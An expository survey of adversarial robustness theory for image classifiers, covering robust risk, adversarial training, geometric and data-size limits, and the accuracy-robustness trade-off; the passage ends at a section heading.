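# Open questions in deep-learning robustness: causes, measures, admissible perturbations and uncertain inputs

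## What robustness means and the four questions it leaves open

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network is robust if it keeps giving the right output when the input changes in ways that should make no difference. Networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately are often not robust, and a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers working on the theory of robust deep learning try to explain such failures, measure them and find training methods that prevent them. Most of this work developed around image classification, so most of its examples are images.

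### Classifiers, loss and training

A classifier f takes an input x and returns a class. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input list by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training improves the weights using a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label y. Gradient descent computes the direction in which each weight should move to lower the average loss on the training data, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

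The aim is a low loss on new data from the same source. This is the standard risk:

standard risk = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over all pairs (x, y) that the source produces. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, point out how much this average leaves out. It assumes that future data follow the same distribution as the training data, and an input that hardly ever occurs hardly affects it, however badly the network handles it.

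### The discovery of adversarial examples

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past a linear classifier and leave it readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every image they tried. The changes were usually too slight to see. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data. The paper called these altered images adversarial examples.

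A second group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, reached a similar result in computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They altered inputs by following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

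### Robust risk and adversarial training

A perturbation, written δ, is a change made to an input before the model sees it. The perturbation set Δ(x) contains the changes of x that a given definition of robustness counts, and its members are the admissible perturbations. An adversarial example is then x + δ for an admissible δ chosen so that the model errs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, speak of "intentionally worst-case perturbations", and robust risk puts the worst case into the average:

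robust risk = E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, then one minus the robust risk is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every admissible perturbation.

*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) uses the word "admissible" formally. The set of admissible perturbations can be anything from arbitrary pixel changes to rotations, and robustness at x is the size of the smallest perturbation in the set that changes the classifier's output. This measure is a distance, whereas robust risk is a loss within a fixed limit. The distance does not depend on the true label, so a useless classifier that gives every image the same output would count as perfectly robust. Robust risk penalises that classifier because it includes the true label, y.

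To limit Δ(x), most work on images uses a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. The L_∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L_2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values per image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) adopts the usual budget for CIFAR-10, an L_∞ norm of at most 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so every value may change by up to 8 levels, all at once. With an L_2 budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, one value may change by half the full range, or all 3,072 may change by a little over 2 levels each.

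Adversarial training means choosing the network's weights to minimise robust risk instead of standard risk. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that later work builds on, in which an attack is nested inside ordinary training. For each batch of images, projected gradient descent searches for a δ that makes the loss high. It repeatedly shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into Δ(x) whenever it falls outside. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, this adjustment reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the paper relies on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

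On CIFAR-10 at the budget of 8 levels, their network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. With ordinary training, the wider of the study's two architectures reached 95.2% on unperturbed images, so the protection reduced accuracy on those images. Later networks have improved on these 2017 figures. Any accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might produce a lower score.

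### Four questions in one formula

One open question is why ordinary training chooses an f with high robust risk. Standard risk doesn't include a maximum over perturbations, so it can't distinguish a classifier that relies on a sturdy pattern from one that relies on a fragile one. Fawzi and colleagues show this with artificial images of a single stripe, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also imperceptibly brighter in the vertical images and darker by the same amount in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can reach zero standard risk using brightness alone, but a tiny shift in all the pixels then reverses its answer. A classifier that uses the stripe's direction also has zero standard risk, but fooling it requires redrawing the stripe. Low standard risk is therefore compatible with high robust risk, though this example can't establish whether the cause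 in real networks is the data, the architecture, the training procedure or the large number of pixels.

Taking the maximum loss over the perturbations is a choice. One could instead take the average loss over random perturbations, or a quantile, which ignores a stated small share of the perturbations and takes the worst of the rest. Robey devotes one chapter to balancing average-case and worst-case performance and another to minimising a quantile of the risk, though that quantile is taken across data distributions rather than changes to one image. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Let x be the brightness of a photograph, on a scale where the classifier answers "day" above 0 and "night" otherwise, and take three test photographs, all classified correctly when unperturbed. For the average, draw δ uniformly at random between −ε and +ε.

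| Test photograph | ε = 0.5: correct in the worst case? | ε = 0.5: share of random δ with a correct answer | ε = 1: correct in the worst case? | ε = 1: share of random δ with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, day | no | 70% | no | 60% |
| x = 0.6, day | yes | 100% | no | 80% |
| x = −1.5, night | yes | 100% | yes | 100% |
| Score | 67% | 90% | 33% | 80% |

The same classifier's score ranges from 33% to 90%. Under a quantile rule, where a photograph passes if at least 75% of the random changes leave it correctly classified, two of the three photographs pass at either budget, so doubling the budget does not change the score. The ranking of two models can also change with the budget. Biggio and Roli draw curves for two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the permitted perturbation grows.

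The gap between average and worst case is modest when a photograph is described by one number, but it becomes enormous when there are thousands. A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, shows why. A perturbation in the direction of the weight vector changes the score as much as possible for its length, while one of the same length in a random direction typically changes it only about 1/√d as much, where d is the number of pixel values. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long to do the same damage, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi and colleagues report the same scaling for nonlinear classifiers, under theoretical conditions. Szegedy and colleagues also measured a large gap on handwritten digits. Chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation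 of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, left it at 51%. A network can thus look safe on average but have no worst-case protection, and which of the two matters depends on whether anyone is looking for the worst case.

The contents of Δ(x) are harder to settle by calculation. The label y stays fixed inside the maximum, so the formula is fair only if no admissible perturbation changes the true class. In the table, the photograph at 0.6 can drop to −0.4 when ε = 1, and the formula counts the answer "night" as an error, though a picture that dark may no longer show daytime. Mądry and colleagues note that, in the extreme, a budget above half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. Norm budgets also exclude changes that ought to count. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters many pixels by far more than 8 levels,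 yet people still see the same object. For data other than images, the application often determines the set. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF file but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed keyword counts only to increase.

Finally, the formula assumes that x is known before it is disturbed, but a scanner or a cheap sensor may deliver only a noisy version of x. Suppose that brightness readings carry a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, that the true brightness alone decides between day and night, and that all true values were equally likely beforehand. A reading of 0.2 then comes from a day photograph with a probability of about 0.66. Even the best possible rule will misclassify about a third of such readings, and adversarial training cannot recover the information that the sensor lost. The sensible output here is a probability.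 Hartmann and Richter recommend Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution and so give less certain answers far from the training data. However, these distributions express uncertainty about the right model, and expressing uncertainty about the true input requires a description of how the noise arose.

### Adversarial perturbations, corruptions and distribution shift

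Researchers use the word robustness for several of these problems, and Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) call it an overloaded term in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. Adversarial perturbations are distinctive because they depend on the model. A person or an algorithm picks δ because this particular f fails on it. Security researchers describe such an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, a scheme set out by Biggio and Roli. In the formula, the loss represents the goal and Δ(x) the capability, while taking the exact maximum amounts to assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model.

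A random corruption, such as sensor noise, blur or snow on the lens, arises independently of the model. Drenkow and colleagues treat natural corruptions as rare draws from the same distribution that produced the ordinary images. In a distribution shift, the distribution itself changes. For a street-sign classifier built for one region, they count a snowstorm there as an unlikely event within the original distribution, but a move to a country with different signs and another language as a shift. They acknowledge that the boundary depends on the distribution assumed at the start. If that distribution could never produce snow, a snowy test set is also a shift. Both problems are serious. Drenkow and colleagues report that accuracy often falls by as much as 30 to 40% on naturally degraded images, with no attacker involved. A good score on adversarial perturbations, random corruptions or distribution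 shifts does not imply a good score on the others, since a small L_∞ budget contains neither heavy snow nor foreign road signs.

The kind of evidence matters for the same reason. A theorem covers every classifier and data distribution that satisfies its assumptions, but real photographs and trained networks may not satisfy them. A successful attack proves that one network fails on one input, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust there, because a better attack may exist. A study of human viewers tests the perturbation set Δ(x) rather than the network. If people also see a different object after an admissible change, the network's supposed error may be a fault in Δ(x).

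## Theorems on why small perturbations can change a prediction

### Linear scores in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to a property that deep networks share with linear classifiers, in which the sign of the score decides the class. An attacker who may change each input value by at most ε shifts the score most by changing every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixel values, d, even when ε stays fixed. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. If every weight is +0.02 or −0.02 and ε is the usual 8/255, the worst-case shift is 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.035.

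Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are built from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If so, a single step should often be enough to fool them. The fast gradient sign method takes that step by shifting every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shifts of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Training the deeper type of network on images altered this way reduced its error on them to 17.9%, while training on random changes of the same size left it between 86% and 91%.

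A shift of 1.9 changes the class only if the original score is smaller than that, and Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the dimension d. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as d increases, both the score and the worst-case shift grow in proportion to d. They tested this by enlarging images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about fifty times as many pixels, filling in the new ones by interpolation and adding slight noise. At both sizes, their linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the test images took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

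The objection depends on the classifier's weights lining up with the images, and high dimension hurts a linear classifier only to the extent that they don't. With the numbers above, suppose that each pixel value lies 0.25 above or below its average and that the classifier scores these differences. If every difference has the same sign as its weight, the score is about 15, and a shift of 1.9 doesn't change the prediction. If the signs are unrelated to the weights, the typical score is only about 0.28, and the same shift easily changes the prediction. Enlarged digits resemble the aligned case because each new pixel nearly copies its neighbours.

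Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the noise and nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. Changing its prediction requires turning the black half grey, which a person would also see.

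Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation is that images vary in only some directions, and the boundary between classes can tilt in the others without reducing accuracy. Suppose the two classes sit at +1 and −1 on one axis and every training image has the value 0 on a second axis. A classifier that takes the sign of (first value + 20 × second value) makes no mistakes on these images, but a perturbation of length 0.05 can change its prediction. If it ignored the second axis, the perturbation would need a length of 1. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, limits the tilt. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) treats curved data similarly. Each dimension of the input space beyond those the data occupy adds a direction that leads away from the data, and a boundary that separates the data well can still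 misclassify points just beside them. The number of dimensions that real classes occupy has to be measured.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account on trained networks. Networks with piecewise-linear activation functions are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The paper reports that images and their fast-gradient-sign versions lie in different regions, and that networks are more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the linear account, but the results rule out only the strict version, in which both images share a region. A network can still be nearly linear across many regions if its slope changes little from one region to the next. The success of single-step attacks is easiest to explain if something like this is true.

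### Concentration of measure on spheres

Arguments from high-dimensional geometry apply to every classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small. For example, the squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of any given equator.

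In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to tell which of two spheres a random point comes from. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always correct, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its answer. Gilmer and colleagues saw no errors when they tested the trained classifier on 20 million points, as *Distance Learner* (2022) recounts, but they found adversarial examples when they searched for them.

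Their theorem shows that if a classifier errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere, however small, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) restates. Of all regions with a given area, a round cap has the least area within any given distance of it. Errors are therefore furthest, on average, from the sphere's other points when they form a cap.

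On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cap containing 1% of the points therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.042. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator, so if errors cover 1% of the sphere, at least half of all points lie within about 0.042 of an error, and at least 99% lie within about 0.084. For comparison, two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

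Making the classifier more accurate moves the nearest error only slightly farther from a typical point. Suppose the spheres have 500 dimensions and errors cover 3 in 10 million of the inner sphere, which is about the highest rate compatible with 10 million error-free test points on it. A typical point then lies within about 0.22 of an error. If the error rate falls three-hundredfold, to one in a billion, the distance rises only to about 0.27. Gilmer and colleagues found that the errors of their trained networks came close to the theoretical limit, and argued that the networks' vulnerability resulted from their small remaining error rate.

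The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is easy to find on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method based on the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, and small perturbations do not remove this distinction. According to the same paper, adversarial training with standard architectures becomes extremely difficult on the spheres as the dimension d grows, even though a robust classifier exists.

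### Distances between real image classes

Photographs are not spread over a sphere. Their pixels depend strongly on one another, and the images of one class occupy only a small part of the space. If CIFAR-10 images were spread over a sphere, the bound would be close to the common L_2 budget of 0.5. Their pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a sphere around the average image would have a radius of about 14, and 0.042 of that radius is 0.58.

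*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) measured the distances between classes in four image data sets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes are about 0.21 apart in the L_∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the closest pair is about 0.09 apart, or three times the budget. Such gaps are large enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose members of classes A and B are always at least 2r apart. For any input, take the distance to the nearest member of B, subtract the distance to the nearest member of A, and divide by 2r. The result is at least 1 on every member of A and at most −1 on every member of B. Moving a member of either class by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the result changes by less than 1 and keeps its sign.

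This construction requires knowing every possible member of both classes. Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between the images in their data sets, and larger samples would contain closer pairs. Their measurements refute the claim that the usual budgets make these classes overlap, but can't show that anyone could learn a robust rule from the available images.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that covers perfect classifiers too. Treat each image as a point in a cube whose sides are the pixel range from 0 to 1. For a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube, consider the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong or that have an adversarial example within L_2 distance ε. The theorem gives

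share ≥ 1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. If images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a budget of 0.5 would be enough to fool any such classifier on at least 85% of them.

For real images, U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with their main directions of variation and computed its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box occupies less than 10^-1000 of the cube. U is at least the inverse of that share, so the formula gives no information until ε reaches about 28, a root-mean-square change of half the full pixel range. The boxes shrank further at higher resolutions, although some of this may be an artefact. To compute the volumes, the team had to expand each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating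 and filtering the originals, and that number barely exceeds the 27,648 dimensions of an image at 96 by 96 pixels.

Even so, attacks became easier as resolution increased. The team trained 192 networks on three sets of photographs, reduced to sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and searched for the smallest change that would fool each network on each image. For the most robust network at each resolution, the table shows the size of change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. The values are calculated from the study's mean squared errors, with the pixel range divided into 255 levels.

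| Photographs | Root-mean-square change per value, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 | Total L_2 length, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Output of ten image generators | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value shrank, but the total length grew because an image of 400 by 400 pixels has 39 times as many values. These results fall between two predictions. The change per value would stay constant if extra pixels merely copied their neighbours, as in Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, and the total length would stay constant if the bound for evenly spread images determined the size of the change. The effect was strongest when the task was to identify which generator had made an image, perhaps because that task relies on faint, fine-grained cues that a higher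 resolution preserves. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

### Limits from data and network size

A robust classifier may exist even when the available training data are not enough to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of distributions in which each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. The paper argues that these two facts do not imply that an algorithm could also learn the robust classifier.

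Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use a simple model to show that robust accuracy can require far more training data than ordinary accuracy. The points in each class are normally distributed around a centre, θ for one class and −θ for the other, with equal noise in every coordinate. A learner can estimate θ by averaging the training points, after reversing the sign of those from the second class, and then classify a new point by its inner product with the estimate. When the noise has a standard deviation of up to order d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates, one training point is enough for high ordinary accuracy. For high robust accuracy under an L_∞ budget, any learning algorithm needs on the order of √d training points, up to a logarithmic factor. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarises the requirement as √d.

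Robust accuracy requires more training data than standard accuracy in this model because errors in the estimate of θ reduce it more. Let the dimension d be 3,072, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 3.7. With one training point, the estimate of each coordinate is mostly noise, but this noise largely averages out over thousands of coordinates, and the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can exploit every noisy weight at once, which reduces accuracy to about 2%. With ten training points, the noise in the weights is about a third as large, and robust accuracy exceeds 99.9%. The number of training points needed for robustness grows with √d because the model allows more noise in higher dimensions. In a second model with binary values, Schmidt and colleagues found that a nonlinear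 classifier could be robust with far fewer samples than a linear one, so the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution.

Network size may impose a further limit. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. If a network gives the training images scores of exactly +1 and −1, its answer cannot change within a distance of 1/L of any of them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples more closely than their noise warrants has, with high probability,

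L ≥ a constant × √(nd/p)

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the output depends smoothly on them. It also assumes that the inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, come from a distribution that satisfies a form of isoperimetry, which means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data. The inputs may also come from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions.

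CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. Leaving out the constant, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. With 11 million parameters, a common size for CIFAR-10 networks, the minimum would be 3.7, and it would fall to 1 only at about 154 million parameters. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extended the law from squared error to the loss functions that classifiers normally use. In the paper's general version, the minimum is inversely proportional to the number of outputs, so having ten classes could lower it tenfold.

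Bubeck and Sellke used the law to explain why Mądry and colleagues found larger networks easier to make robust, but it explains much less about why ordinary networks are so fragile. A Lipschitz constant of 3.7 would guarantee a safe distance of about 0.27 of the typical image length, many times larger than the usual perturbation budgets. So networks of ordinary size are far more fragile than the law requires, unless the omitted constant is very large.

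The isoperimetry assumption matters even more than the constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu and colleagues, 2022) drops it and obtains a minimum Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d. This weaker bound would allow networks with about as many parameters as training examples to be smooth. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains the difference. Isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than general probability theory only while the Lipschitz constant is below about √d, which is again about 55 for CIFAR-10.

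### What gradient descent selects

Even when a network can represent a robust solution, training may find a different one. Many settings of the weights classify the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, although the loss function has no explicit term favoring them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer networks whose training images, as vectors, are nearly at right angles to one another. Earlier theorems had established that gradient descent with very small steps moves towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Small weights also keep the boundary far from the data in a linear classifier, but the paper proves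 that they do not in these two-layer networks. With m training images of length √d, every solution of this kind has adversarial examples at a distance of order √(d/m), whereas another network of the same type classifies the same images correctly under perturbations of order √d.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for data in clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The trained network classifies new data well, even when it has far more parameters than training examples, but it is much less robust than it could be. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) identified a mechanism in which each hidden unit (an intermediate value the network computes) learns an average of many cluster centres instead of responding to one.

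Suppose the data form 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres have length R and lie at right angles to one another. A network has two hidden units, each with a weight vector equal to the sum of one class's centres, and it predicts the class whose unit responds more strongly. A point at one centre gets its whole score from that centre, but an attacker can add a small multiple of all 50 of the other class's centres and subtract the same multiple of all 50 of its own class's centres. The prediction flips when the combined change reaches a length of only R/√100, or 0.1R. A classifier that finds the nearest centre would withstand any perturbation up to about 0.71R.

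Two changes can remove the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues proved that a network learns the centres separately if its training labels state the cluster as well as the class, and that one can then build a classifier with the best possible robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the ordinary labels but replaced the hidden units' activation function with one that raises positive values to a power. This favours units that match one centre closely over units that match many weakly, and according to their analysis the resulting network is robust. Since the data are the same, the fragility here must come from the combination of architecture, labels and gradient descent. But real image classes are not clusters at right angles, and practical networks have many more than two layers.

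### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution in which no training method could avoid the conflict between robustness and accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One input value equals the label with a probability of, for example, 95% and is reversed otherwise. Each of d further values is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a tiny mean, +η or −η, whose sign matches the label. Each of these further values is almost useless alone, but with d = 3,072 and η = 0.054, the sign of their sum matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

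An attacker who can change every value by 2η can shift the average of each weak value from +η to −η, which makes the weak values look exactly as they would for the other class but barely changes the strong value. Under the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong value. If p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while a classifier that uses only the strong value has an ordinary and robust accuracy of 95%.

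More data would not help, since the bound applies to every classifier, including one that knows the distribution exactly. The result assumes that the budget is large enough to reverse the weak evidence completely and that the strong evidence is sometimes wrong. If the strong evidence were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures. Yang and colleagues' measurements are evidence that image classes are closer to this case, at least at the usual budgets. The loss of accuracy that Mądry and colleagues found with adversarial training may therefore be due to limited data or imperfect training. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images contain weak but useful patterns like those in the model.

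Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, looked for a trade-off in an actual network. They inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images, which raised ordinary accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. Accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack fell from 0.07% to 0.00%, but this is little evidence of a trade-off because the original network had almost no robustness to lose. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constants after the attack restored accuracy to 88.11%, so most of the damage came through pixels that had never varied during training. This fits Tanay and Griffin's idea that a boundary can tilt freely in directions where the data do not vary. However, the attacks were not adapted to the reset, and one aimed only at the original pixels might have succeeded just as well, so the restored accuracy is not evidence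 of a robust network.

### Networks that have not been trained

Adversarial examples also appear in untrained networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient finds them in fully connected networks with random weights. The paper notes that isoperimetry can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why such a simple search finds them.

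*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a corresponding result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. For a fixed input and random weights, a single gradient step changes the predicted class with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the length of the step is of order 1/√d times the length of the input, where d is the number of input values, and this is essentially the smallest possible. The length of an image divided by √d is its root-mean-square pixel value, so if that value is around 0.5, the step has a length of roughly 0.5, ignoring constant factors, which is about the usual L_2 budget for CIFAR-10.

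The proof combines three facts about such networks that each hold with high probability. The output score is at most a constant a in magnitude. The gradient's length is at least a constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient, the hard part of the proof, by splitting each convolution into separate frequencies.

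The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its most important limitation is that it applies only to weights before training. A random network's weights are unrelated to the image, as in the linear example with a typical score of 0.28, and training is meant to change that. The theorem shows that fragility can be present before training, but not whether ordinary training removes it, preserves it or replaces it with a different kind.

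### Unavoidable for the data or produced by training

A proof that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some data must bound the robust accuracy of every possible classifier, as Tsipras and colleagues' proof does for their distribution. A single robust classifier would refute such a claim. A proof that a training method is at fault must show that the method produces a fragile network and that a robust one exists for the same data and budget, as the results on clusters do. Schmidt and colleagues' model fits neither category, because a robust classifier exists but no training method can find it reliably from too few examples.

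More training data would improve robustness in Schmidt and colleagues' model but would not raise the limit on robust accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. A new activation function could make a network robust on the clustered data, but it could not separate classes that already overlap within the perturbation budget.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* treats human vision as proof that a classifier of natural photographs can be both accurate and robust to small perturbations. If that is right, the photographs alone do not explain why networks are fragile to such perturbations. The cause could still be too little training data, since people learn to see from far more than 50,000 small pictures. For the deep networks used in practice, no theorem yet distinguishes that possibility from a fault in gradient descent.

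## Experiments that alter the training data

The theorem on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness assumes that the data contain many faint patterns that predict the class. If photographs contain such patterns, a network that learns only these patterns should still classify ordinary photographs well. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by changing the training images but not the training method.

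### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word feature for any function f that turns an image into a number. It could measure how furry an object looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They consider two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and scale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

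E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if some of this correlation remains after the worst admissible perturbation of every image:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even when γ is 0.

The distribution in the trade-off theorem contains both kinds. Its one strong value matches the label 95% of the time and has a correlation of 0.90 with it. An attacker who shifts this value by 0.108 lowers the correlation only to 0.79. The sum of the 3,072 weak values has a slightly higher correlation with the label, 0.95, but shifting each of them by 0.108 changes it to −0.95.

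Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with normally distributed values. Suppose one value averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second value is smaller but more reliable, and the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a perturbation of length 0.125 can change its answer for a typical input. Using the first value alone reduces accuracy to 84% but raises the required length to 1. According to their theorem, adversarial training with an L_2 budget acts as if every direction had extra variance, which shrinks the weight on the second value.

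In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) argues that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty because every distribution has such features. For any robust feature, there is a function that matches it on all real images and differs only at points very close to them, and this function counts as useful and non-robust. We therefore learn nothing about photographs from the definition alone. The experiments are more informative because a network must learn its features from altered images and then use them on new, unmodified ones.

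### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

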